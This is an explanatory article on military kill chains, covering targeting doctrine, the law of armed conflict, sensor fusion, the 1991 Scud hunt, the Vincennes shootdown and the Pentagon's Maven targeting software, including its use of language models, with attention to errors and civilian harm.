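# Integrated kill chains: sensor fusion, autonomous drones, targeting engines and cyber operations

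## What a kill chain is and where people enter it

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which an armed force finds a target, attacks it and checks the result. American forces count six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The wording dates from October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that early in the 21st century it would be possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

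Over several decades, armed forces have added four technologies to this sequence. Sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of what an object is and where it is. Targeting engines are programs that propose or rank targets, or match them with weapons, for a person to approve. Some drones can steer themselves through part of an attack. Cyber operations disrupt, deceive or disable an opponent's systems through computer networks. All four can shorten the time between seeing something and striking it, and can move or remove decisions that people used to make.

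A kill chain could run quickly long before today's targeting software. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike during the invasion of Iraq. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. it had bombed the spot. Most of that hour passed before the bomber changed course. The strike did not kill Hussein, whom US troops captured that December.

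### Decisions made before the target appears

In a hypothetical case, a sensor picks up a truck on a road in enemy territory, carrying something long under a tarpaulin that may be a missile launcher. By then, people have already decided much of what will happen to the truck.

The commander has set objectives and issued guidance. In *JP 3-60* (2018), the U.S. Department of Defense's targeting manual for all the services, that guidance covers which targets matter most, what counts as adequate identification, which actions forces may take and who may validate a target. Rules of engagement, the directives on when and how forces may fight, narrow the choices further. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. A command that faces ballistic missiles would already hold files on the launchers it expects to meet.

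People also choose the examples that recognition software learns from and set the level of confidence at which it raises an alert. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports a claim by Palantir, a US software company, that its MetaConstellation platform automatically notifies operators when conditions set by users are met. In *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, an army scores residents from 1 to 10 and treats anyone at 7 or above as an enemy fighter.

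The choice of threshold has large effects. Suppose that 1,000 trucks use the road in a day and five of them carry launchers. A strict threshold might catch three of the five and wrongly flag ten ordinary trucks. A loose one might catch all five but wrongly flag a hundred ordinary trucks, so that about 95% of its alerts are wrong. Whoever sets the threshold is weighing the risk of missing launchers against the risk of putting civilian drivers under suspicion, perhaps weeks before anyone looks at this particular truck.

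Deliberate targeting covers targets prepared early enough to go into a plan or the air tasking order, the schedule that assigns aircraft to missions. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up too late for that. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with moving ones. If planners expect a launcher in the area, they can prepare the strike and leave its time open. The launcher is then an "on-call" target, prepared through deliberate targeting but usually struck through dynamic targeting. If nobody expected the launcher, staff have to do the same work during current operations, typically within a 24-hour period. The U.S. Department of Defense applies the same general standards of rigour in both cases, but accepts that a dynamic target may come with less detail.

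### Following the truck through six steps

**Find.** A radar satellite image shows a long vehicle where there was none the day before. Software that compares images can flag the change, and a drone can fly down the road for another look. A cyber operation might give access to a movement order or a traffic camera; the army in the Airwars story watches its suspect through hacked street cameras. Commanders decide where to point the sensors. An analyst then assesses the detection and can pursue it at once, pass it to the people planning later strikes, keep watching or discard it.

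**Fix.** Staff now have to establish what the truck is and exactly where it is. They turn more sensors on it and fuse the results, such as a drone's heat image, a radar return and an intercepted radio signal. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification, which here mean establishing whether the truck is hostile, whether it is a launcher or a pipe carrier, and, where possible, what its crew intends. Software may estimate an 85% chance that the truck is a launcher, but a person has to decide whether that is enough under the rules of engagement. Without positive identification, there is no valid target. Staff also estimate how long the truck will stay exposed.

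**Track.** A track is the running record of one object's estimated position, motion and identity. If the truck enters a tunnel and three similar trucks come out, the record breaks, and staff may have to repeat the fix step and even the find step. Software can predict where the truck will emerge, a drone can wait there, and access to the enemy's network might yield the truck's own position reports. People decide whether the truck is worth following, since a drone watching this road can't watch another. They can also trace the truck back through stored recordings, which may reveal a depot or show that it came from a building site.

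**Target.** In US usage, this is also the name of the step in which staff choose a response and get it approved. They check the truck against the no-strike list, the law and the rules of engagement. They work out which weapon would have the desired effect, a task known as weaponeering, and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague, notes that armed forces often use AI for identification, weaponeering and damage estimates. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, can present a commander with strike options, according to Pigman (2026), in *AI at war*. The same six steps apply to non-lethal action, so one option might be a cyber operation that cuts the launcher off from its headquarters but leaves the truck intact.

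Under the U.S. Department of Defense manual, a purely "mechanistic or numeric process" may not decide whether to authorise a strike that could hurt civilians, so an estimate of civilian harm is not enough by itself. If the expected harm exceeds criteria set for the theatre of war, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. In other cases, someone much lower in the chain of command may hold the authority, and commanders can delegate it to an aircrew with conditions for releasing the weapon. Whoever holds the authority can approve the strike, refuse it or ask for more evidence.

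**Engage.** The order goes to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it. A drone may carry the weapon or be the weapon. If jamming cuts its radio link, onboard software can handle terminal guidance, the steering in the last part of the flight. A cyber operation might meanwhile blind a radar that protects the road. Identification continues throughout the engagement, so an operator who sees a school bus pull up beside the truck should still be able to abort. How late they can do so depends on the weapon and the link, and it may be impossible once the link is lost.

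**Assess.** Sensors return to the site, and software can compare images from before and after the strike. Analysts judge whether the weapon hit, whether the truck was in fact a launcher, whether civilians died and whether to strike again. A crater is visible within minutes, but establishing the effects of a cyber operation may take days, weeks or months. People can also discover at this stage that a threshold or a database entry was wrong, if they look for more than a destroyed vehicle.

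A single armed drone with good sensors can find, fix, track and strike the truck and then film the result. According to the manual, when the aircraft that finds a target can also attack it, the strike is likely to go through a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military autonomy often describe human control by a person's position relative to a loop. With a person in the loop, the weapon cannot attack the truck until somebody approves the attack. With a person on the loop, the weapon can select and attack the truck by itself while a supervisor watches and can stop it. With people out of the loop, nobody is involved after somebody activates the weapon.

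These terms usually cover only the decision to engage. An officer who approves a strike is in the loop, but software alone may have chosen which trucks the officer sees. A person who launches a weapon that needs no further approval has still chosen where it flies, for how long and what it may search for. A supervisor on the loop may have four minutes to intervene or only four seconds. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another, and they treat decision support separately from autonomous weapons, which states define in different ways.

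### What the law requires of the people who decide

The law of armed conflict places three duties on those who plan or decide on an attack: distinction, proportionality and precaution. Their main written source is *Additional Protocol I*, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in its casebook that customary law also contains rules on the conduct of hostilities. Customary law arises from the general practice of states and binds them whether or not they have joined a treaty.

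Distinction means attacking only military objectives and never civilians or civilian objects. An object qualifies as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A missile launcher clearly qualifies, unlike a truckload of drainpipes for a housing estate. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one.

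Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A launcher parked beside an apartment block may therefore be a legitimate target but unlawful to strike at that time. The test is based on what the attacker expected before the attack, and the treaty gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. ICRC (2020) describes the prohibition on disproportionate attacks as absolute, so an attacker cannot justify a violation by arguing that compliance was impractical.

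Precaution means doing everything feasible to verify the target, and choosing weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. It also means calling off an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. For the truck, that could mean sending the drone for a closer look, using a smaller warhead or waiting until the road leaves the town. Civilian deaths alone do not prove a violation, but as an ICRC report on an expert meeting explains, incidental harm is lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect excessive harm.

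Quéguiner, reviewing the attacker's obligations in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, treats what is "feasible" as their limit, so the precautions required depend on technology and time. A second drone overhead makes another check feasible, but a three-minute deadline may rule that check out, though somebody also had to decide whether the deadline was necessary.

Lawyers disagree about whether a human must carry out these assessments. One reading of the treaty is that it prescribes an analysis, which a machine might one day complete as well as a person. The ICRC has told the United Nations that computer outputs must support human decision-making, not hinder or replace it. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) proposes constraints on the design and use of decision-support systems to preserve human judgement in legal determinations.

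### Why faster sensing puts pressure on approval

Suppose that the strike on the truck takes 80 minutes, and that better sensors and software then make detection and identification ten times faster. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 30 | 3 |
| Identify | 20 | 2 |
| Choose a weapon | 10 | 10 |
| Approve | 15 | 15 |
| Strike | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 35 |
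| Approval as a share of the total | 19% | 43% |

Approval still takes the officer 15 minutes, but it has gone from under a fifth of the total time to the largest single item. Further gains in sensing would achieve little, because even instant detection and identification would leave 30 minutes, half of them spent on approval. A commander who wants a faster chain will therefore look at shortening approval.

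The number of cases adds to the pressure. An officer who spends 15 minutes on each case can handle four an hour. If faster software sends twelve an hour, the headquarters has to find two more officers, let cases wait or cut the time to five minutes each.

Delay is also risky, because the truck may drive off or fire its missile at a city. The U.S. Air Force tells commanders to weigh the danger of missing a target against the risks of a compressed decision, including civilian harm, strikes on friendly forces and the use of a poorly suited weapon. It also recommends doing as much as possible in parallel and settling guidance in advance, which saves time without shortening the final look at the target. Establishing what people do when approval time shrinks requires evidence that arithmetic cannot provide.

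### Errors that travel together

Speed is of little use if the chain breaks. Suppose the chain has five links that fail independently, and each works 90% of the time. The chance that all five work is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chain fails about two times in five.

In practice, the links are seldom independent, because they draw on the same data. For example, an old database entry might wrongly list the yard where the truck parks as a missile depot. The software then raises the truck's score. The analyst sees the label "depot" and concludes that the tarpaulin hides a launcher. The damage estimate includes no civilian workers, and after the strike the assessor records a destroyed launcher. The four checks appear to agree because they all repeat the error in the database.

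Two checks that each miss 10% of wrong identifications will together miss only 1% if they are independent, but may miss the full 10% if both rely on the same entry. Dependence can still make the whole chain work more often. If all five links, each working 90% of the time, always failed together, the chain would also work 90% of the time, instead of the 59% expected if they failed independently. But then no link could catch another's error, and the wrong strikes would look well supported.

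The U.S. Air Force describes several everyday sources of such errors. Incompatible versions of its main targeting database have forced staff to improvise data transfers, and maps drawn to different reference systems can put the same coordinates in different places. The Air Force says everyone should ideally work from the same databases. That removes mismatches between offices, but a wrong entry then reaches every office at once.

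### Chains, webs and the word "integrated"

In a chain, a particular sensor reports to a particular headquarters, which tasks a particular weapon. If the aircraft assigned to the truck turns back with engine trouble, staff have to find another and brief its crew. A kill web is a network in which any suitable sensor can pass a target to any suitable weapon, so a ship's missile or another drone could take over.

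A web is attractive partly because backups make it more reliable. If each of the five links works 90% of the time, all five work together about 59% of the time. If each link has an independent backup that is just as reliable, each pair works 99% of the time and all five work together about 95% of the time. The gain disappears where the backups share a satellite link or a faulty database. A web also makes it harder for the approving officer to know where a report came from, since the route may differ with every target.

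Armed forces and contractors call both arrangements "integrated", though the word covers a wide range of automation. The U.S. Department of Defense describes command posts as acting as a "single, integrated" entity when networks and common interactive displays connect them. That can mean little more than a shared screen. An officer sees the truck on the map, picks up a telephone and asks for an aircraft. In a more automated arrangement, software sends the truck's coordinates to an aircraft's computer and a pilot checks them before firing. In the most automated arrangement, the drone sends the coordinates straight to a missile battery, which fires unless somebody intervenes.

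## Combining sensors into one picture, from the 1970s to 2016

Engineers were trying to connect distant sensors to precise weapons by the 1970s. NATO expected a Soviet attack in Europe to come in waves, and wanted to hit the second wave before it reached the front. In 1978 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called Assault Breaker to do this. According to Aviation Week, it combined airborne radar, ground-launched missiles and self-guided submunitions. The radar, Pave Mover, would detect armoured columns far behind the front. A missile would then fly to the area and release its submunitions, small munitions that would home in on the tanks.

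The parts of Assault Breaker entered service separately. DARPA's *Assault Breaker* says four years of work laid the foundation for several later systems, including the Joint STARS surveillance aircraft and the Global Hawk drone. *Legacy Takes Flight* traces the radar Joint STARS uses to detect moving vehicles back to Pave Mover. One submunition design reached the US Air Force in what DARPA calls the Sensor-Fuzed Weapon, but only in 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

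Soviet officers called the same combination a "reconnaissance-strike complex", a single system that would join reconnaissance, automated command and long-range precision weapons. *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the Washington research centre CSBA, quotes Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff. In 1984 he predicted that conventional weapons would become at least ten times as destructive and approach weapons of mass destruction in effectiveness.

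The Soviet Union had the theory but lagged in the sensors and computers it required. In a foreword published by CSBA, Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, recalled that Americans were laying the technical groundwork while Soviet theorists thought through the consequences. His office concluded that further American investment would usefully deepen Soviet worries. Soviet alarm is weak evidence that the American systems worked, because the theorists were reacting largely to plans and prototypes.

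### The hunt for Scud launchers in 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, many of them from mobile launchers. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the US commander, had called the missiles "militarily insignificant". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*, commanders did not turn to the mobile launchers until four days into the air campaign. The attacks on cities soon made the launchers a political emergency, and the coalition sent many aircraft into the western desert, including two prototype Joint STARS aircraft designed to follow large troop movements.

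Aircrews could see a Scud launch from far away, but finding the launcher was much harder. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, a 1993 study by Thomas Keaney and Eliot Cohen excerpted by PBS, reports that strike aircraft crews saw 42 launches but located the target well enough to release weapons in only eight cases (19%). Those eight attacks did not necessarily destroy a launcher. Even when the launch point was known to within a small area almost in real time, the sensors on the F-15E and F-16 were very unlikely to pick out the vehicle.

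Accounts differ on why. SOF News' *Desert Storm* says Iraqi crews camouflaged their launchers, moved them at night, drove off quickly after firing and set out sophisticated decoys, which also made it hard to confirm claimed kills. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* quotes a harsher critic, Friedman, who said the Air Force had failed to find a handful of launchers even though they were unmasked and on flat ground.

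Launches did fall, from five a day in the first ten days to one a day over the last 33, according to a declassified US account on GulfLINK (1996), a Pentagon website, which credits the hunt. The hunt could have had this effect even if aircraft destroyed few launchers, because crews who spend more time hiding fire less often. Iraq may also have been saving missiles. Scuds remained a threat until late in the war. On 25 February, one hit a US barracks in Dhahran, killing 28 people and injuring 100. The difficulty of finding mobile launchers matters even more when they carry nuclear missiles.

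### Network-centric warfare

Assault Breaker linked particular sensors to particular weapons. Cebrowski and Garstka (1998), in *Network Centric Warfare*, promoted the broader idea of forces sharing information across networks. According to *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age*, better information would give every level of command a shared awareness of the situation, commanders would use that awareness to act faster, and dispersed units could organise themselves for urgent tasks.

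Early advocates of the concept had not fully explained how to build such a system, or whether everyone would join one network or several. Some years later, *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, from the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, described progress in Afghanistan and Iraq as most encouraging but conceded that a great deal of work remained. Cebrowski headed that office, so he was assessing his own idea. The value of such a network for targeting also depends on how well people and software combine the reports it carries.

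### From separate reports to one track

Suppose a radar aircraft and a drone each report a truck on a road. The radar's typical position error is 100 metres and the drone's is 30 metres. Software first has to convert both reports to the same time and map coordinates. If the drone's report is six seconds newer, a truck travelling at 60 km/h will have moved 100 metres between the two reports. An undetected clock error of six seconds would therefore add a position error of 100 metres.

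The software then has to determine whether the reports belong to the same truck, a task that engineers call association. Two reports of one truck would typically differ by √(100² + 30²), or about 104 metres. A program that accepts up to three times that difference will treat reports as possible matches even when they are just over 300 metres apart. On a road with a truck every 100 metres, several trucks would qualify. The program can narrow the choice by comparing speed, direction and size, or wait for further reports.

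Once it has matched a report to a track, the software updates the track. It predicts where the truck should be from its last known position and speed, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller error. The same rule combines two sensors. If their errors are independent and neither sensor is off in a consistent direction, the error σ of the best combined estimate is given by:

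1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

With errors of 100 and 30 metres, the right-hand side is 0.0001 + 0.00111, which makes σ about 29 metres. Adding the radar barely improves on the drone alone, because the calculation gives the radar only about 8% of the weight. If the two reported positions are 60 metres apart, the fused position is five metres from the drone's. A second drone as accurate as the first would have reduced the error to 21 metres.

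Without new measurements, the prediction becomes less accurate, and nearby vehicles make it easy to attach the next report to the wrong track. DefenceTalk's *AMSTE Demonstrates Improved Tracking Capability with Live JDAM* describes an American test of this problem. Eighteen military vehicles manoeuvred for three hours while the system tried to track selected ones. The preliminary results included a track that relied on an operator's help. The team also used tracking data to steer a bomb in flight towards a moving target.

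Estimating what an object is takes a separate calculation. Suppose five of every 1,000 trucks on the road carry missile launchers, and a sensor recognises 90% of launchers but mistakes 10% of ordinary trucks for launchers. One positive report raises the chance that a truck is a launcher from 0.5% to about 4%. A second positive report from an independent sensor of the same quality raises it to 29%, and a third to 79%. An analyst who ignored how rare launchers are would greatly overestimate the chance after the first report.

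Finally, the system has to pass on each estimate with its uncertainty and the age and source of the data. If the next headquarters receives only a red dot marked "launcher", nobody there can tell whether the position is accurate to within 29 metres or 290, or whether the identification is 29% or 79% likely to be right.

### How a fused picture goes wrong

The formula for combining positions assumes that both reports describe the same object. Suppose two drones, each with an error of 30 metres, report two different trucks 80 metres apart. The gap is small enough for software to treat them as one truck. It then places that truck halfway between the real ones, 40 metres from each. It gives the error as 21 metres, so the fused position appears more precise than either report even though it is less accurate.

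Counting one source twice creates false confidence even when the original report is right. If a drone report reaches headquarters by two routes and the software treats the copies as independent, the stated error falls from 30 metres to 21. Ten copies would bring it below ten metres. In the identity example, a repeated report would raise the apparent chance of a launcher from 4% to 29%. This can easily happen by accident in a network, because one headquarters may fuse a report and send the result to another that already has the original.

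Old data can be just as misleading. If a truck is travelling at 60 km/h, a position that was correct 30 seconds ago is now 500 metres out, and software that assumes a steady course will misplace the truck if it turns. Deception is harder to correct with more measurements. Several sensors can give closely matching positions for a decoy because the decoy is physically there. Another sensor helps only if it measures something the decoy doesn't imitate.

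Even a perfect position would not show what a target is or whether attacking it would be lawful. Sensors can locate the truck to within a metre without revealing what is under the tarpaulin. If it is a launcher, an attack must still satisfy the rule of proportionality. An intelligence officer may correctly identify an enemy soldier, but the law protects that soldier if he has just surrendered. A civilian lorry can also become a military objective when soldiers load it with ammunition. Sensors can contribute evidence on all these matters beyond the target's position.

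### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combined radar and other data into tracks, correctly tracked the airliner's position and altitude. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the seven-minute flight from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

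Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. Intelligence reports had warned of a possible attack around 4 July, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. When the airliner took off from there, an operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing instructions required for tracks that began in Iran. The crew had airline timetables, but the flight was 27 minutes late.

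The mistaken identification as a fighter probably began with an association error, in which a real signal from one aircraft was attributed to another. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code. The airliner answered throughout in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The ship's identification supervisor also saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that US intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas, but the area from which his equipment read transponder replies stayed near the airport for almost 90 seconds. Investigators concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the Mode II reply, and that unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried it to the ship.

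The supervisor reported a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the large display. One officer stood and said the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. Aboard USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members also thought it was an Iranian airliner. They recalled telling the officer directing their ship's response, who did not remember hearing it.

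The aircraft's track number changed as well. Vincennes first assigned it 4474, while Sides reported it over the shared data link as 4131. The Vincennes system correctly matched the two, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, the British ship HMS Manchester used 4474 on the link for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. One Vincennes operator selected the strike aircraft's track for five seconds, when its recorded speed was 448 knots. The identification supervisor later remembered the airliner flying at 445 knots, though its actual speed was about 380.

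The investigators found no case of two aircraft sharing the number 4131, and concluded that no track crossover had occurred on the link. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, added that the sailor who reported the airliner as descending would have had its rising altitude on his own console. If the crew briefly read another aircraft's data under the number 4474, that could have added to the confusion, but it does not readily explain that sailor's repeated reports.

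The captain received correct ranges and altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. The sailor, the ship's tactical information coordinator, then began reporting a descent. The tapes show the airliner climbing from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. Several crew members remembered it at about 7,800 feet. In one case, the investigators matched that figure to the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the strike, when it was falling towards the sea.

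They did not find a definite cause for the false descent. The coordinator may have confused range with altitude, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously fit evidence to what they already expect. The reports were harder to check because the large screens could not show altitude in real time, so officers had to read it from their own consoles. The captain's main air-defence adviser passed on the reports without checking the altitude himself, and testified that he had "reacted to people" he considered reliable. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and was still directing the gunboat fight during that time.

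Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that altitude alone was decisive and argued that the crew would have treated the aircraft as hostile even without the F-14 label. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, he said Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, reasoning that left an unidentified aircraft to show it was harmless.

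The investigators wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the combat system. That data would have corrected the false report that the aircraft was descending, but Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, and the track had been labelled "assumed enemy" from the start. The American officers who conducted and reviewed the inquiry cleared the crew of culpable conduct and assigned part of the blame to Iran. They were judging their own forces, so these conclusions are weaker evidence than their reconstruction of events from the tapes. Relying more on automation would not have fully solved the problem either. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft after the system misclassified them.

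### More video than analysts could watch

After 2001, US drones circled over roads and houses in Afghanistan and Iraq for hours, sending back continuous video. A moving-target radar produces positions and speeds that software can place on a map, but with video, somebody had to notice a vehicle or a person before anyone could track or identify it.

Sixty drones flying around the clock would record 1,440 hours of video a day. If each analyst watched one screen for eight hours, it would take 180 analysts to see everything once, not counting days off or second looks at anything doubtful. An analyst who has spent most of a shift looking at an empty road may also miss an important truck when it appears.

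Analysts gave priority to live operations, and a great deal of other footage was stored without anyone examining it closely. Some of it might have shown where a truck had come from, or that the people visiting a suspected weapons store were a family. More drones only added to the backlog, and in 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to automate part of the footage review.

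## Software that finds and ranks targets, 2017 to 2025

Targeting engines come in two main kinds. Object detectors pick out vehicles, aircraft or buildings in video and satellite images. Project Maven began with object detection. Scoring systems rate people or buildings on records of behaviour, such as whom a person contacts and where he goes. Lavender, an Israeli program that journalists revealed in 2024, reportedly scores people. An analyst can check a detector's result by looking at the image. A photograph rarely shows whether a man belongs to an armed group, so an analyst checking his score has to review the intelligence behind it.

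### Project Maven and the labelled video

Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, joined a Pentagon strategy group in 2016 and argued that it should concentrate on AI. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that Bob Work, the deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo in 2017 that created a team to work on AI and put Cukor in charge.

Satellite images had added to the backlog of drone footage. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research centre. Cukor later recalled that before Maven, analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

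To build a detector, people go through video frame by frame, draw a box around each object and name it. A program then adjusts its settings until its boxes and names match theirs, and developers test it on footage not used in training. In use, the detector draws a labeled box on the analyst's screen wherever its confidence passes a threshold. Its accuracy depends on the training examples. If most of them show pickup trucks on dry ground, it may fail to recognize the same trucks in snow.

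Maven's developers first trained their models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. Bot Mutiny's news summary *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) repeats these figures. An accuracy of 30% could mean that the models found 30 of every 100 vehicles, leaving analysts to find the other 70 by eye. It could also mean that only 30 of every 100 detections were correct, leaving analysts with 70 false alarms to clear.

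Later versions still had trouble with unfamiliar conditions. Snow, dense foliage and decoys can all defeat Maven, and its accuracy can still fall below 30% in deserts where the weather changes the landscape abruptly, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Soldiers told Probasco's team that a detector got worse as the weather shifted. Developers working alongside the unit in 90-day cycles then improved it. This arrangement corrects the failures that users notice, but no one will report a vehicle that both the software and the analyst miss.

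In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in Syria. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not establish who was in it.

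Google was an early technology partner on Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested military work. Palantir replaced it and has been the main industry partner since. The project continued, and Probasco counts at least 21 companies that later worked on the system. By May 2025 the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion.

Maven is now the name of a whole Pentagon programme, including the detectors. The Maven Smart System (MSS) is the platform where people view the detections and act on them.

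### From a detection to a strike order

MSS puts information from many sources on one map. The sources can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. The version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson. Before MSS, analysts moved between systems that could not exchange data and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another.

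CSIS used Pentagon demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents to reconstruct how operators use the platform. When a drone films the truck from the earlier example, a detector marks the truck with a yellow box on the operator's screen. A person checks the label and accepts or rejects it. If the truck becomes a target, the operator selects it and the software lists the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it, ranked by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The strike request goes up the chain of command for approval. The operator then sends the order from the same screen, watches the strike through the available sensors and stores the damage assessment.

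Ranking the options involves judgements that the operator may not notice. Suppose an armed drone 20 km away could reach the truck in eight minutes, and a jet 90 km away could reach it in six. Ranking by time puts the jet first. If the jet carries a much heavier bomb, the top option is also more dangerous for people living beside the road. MSS can display information about civilians in the area, so the operator may well notice the problem. But whoever decided how much weight to give speed, fuel and blast has already influenced which option seems obvious.

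Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Each transfer took time and risked a mistyped coordinate. Some transfers may also have prompted another person to recheck the target.

CSIS concludes that MSS can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because the interface lets people validate the software's labels. A validation button does not guarantee that they check carefully. If analysts really spent 3% of their time on analysis, they did about 14 minutes of it in an eight-hour shift. Software that gathers the data could give them hours more to think about each target, but a commander could also use those hours to process more targets.

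According to Airwars, Ukraine received a basic version of Maven in 2022 to help identify Russian vehicles, people and buildings, with mixed results. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI has mostly helped US operations with unknown or moving targets, while people compiled the lists of fixed ones. The Maven Smart System (MSS) had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, and US forces relied on it heavily in the 2026 war with Iran.

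### What language models added

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that can answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, onto classified networks. Claude supplied the language functions of MSS until a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 put that arrangement in doubt.

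A detector can identify a truck at a certain place at three o'clock. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that a language model can find patterns over time in thousands of such detections. It might find, for example, that similar trucks have visited the same yard every Tuesday for two months. Batir said the models could also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

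Palantir's documents also describe more routine uses. Analysts can upload files and ask questions about them, set up assistants for particular tasks or build small tools without writing code. Another function helps staff apply the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, normally a slow process. In a demonstration that Palantir published in 2023, an analyst asks an assistant about enemy activity, receives several proposed responses and moves one forward in the same window. The demonstration used a fictional scenario and showed planned functions, so it is not evidence of how soldiers use MSS.

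Language models also make some errors harder to spot. When detection software mistakenly draws a yellow box around a water tank, an analyst can see the error on the image. If a model writes that a yard is "probably a supply depot", the analyst has to trace the sentence back to the detections and reports behind it. Some of those detections may be wrong, and the model may have added a connection that none of the sources supports. Fluent text can make analysts less likely to check.

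An anonymous US official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, a task that once took 50 minutes would take one. CSIS repeats the estimate but gives no breakdown by step and cites no test to support it. The official almost certainly did not mean the whole kill chain, since language models do not make drones fly faster.

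### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known evidence for the efficiency of MSS comes from Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. According to the Pentagon, the series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise. Soldiers and developers practise finding targets, ruling out unlawful ones, setting priorities and assigning weapons. They start with simple simulations and end by firing live rounds at practice targets.

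According to Probasco, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using MSS matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in US military history. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the imagery agency, later said that the small team had outperformed the Iraq cell.

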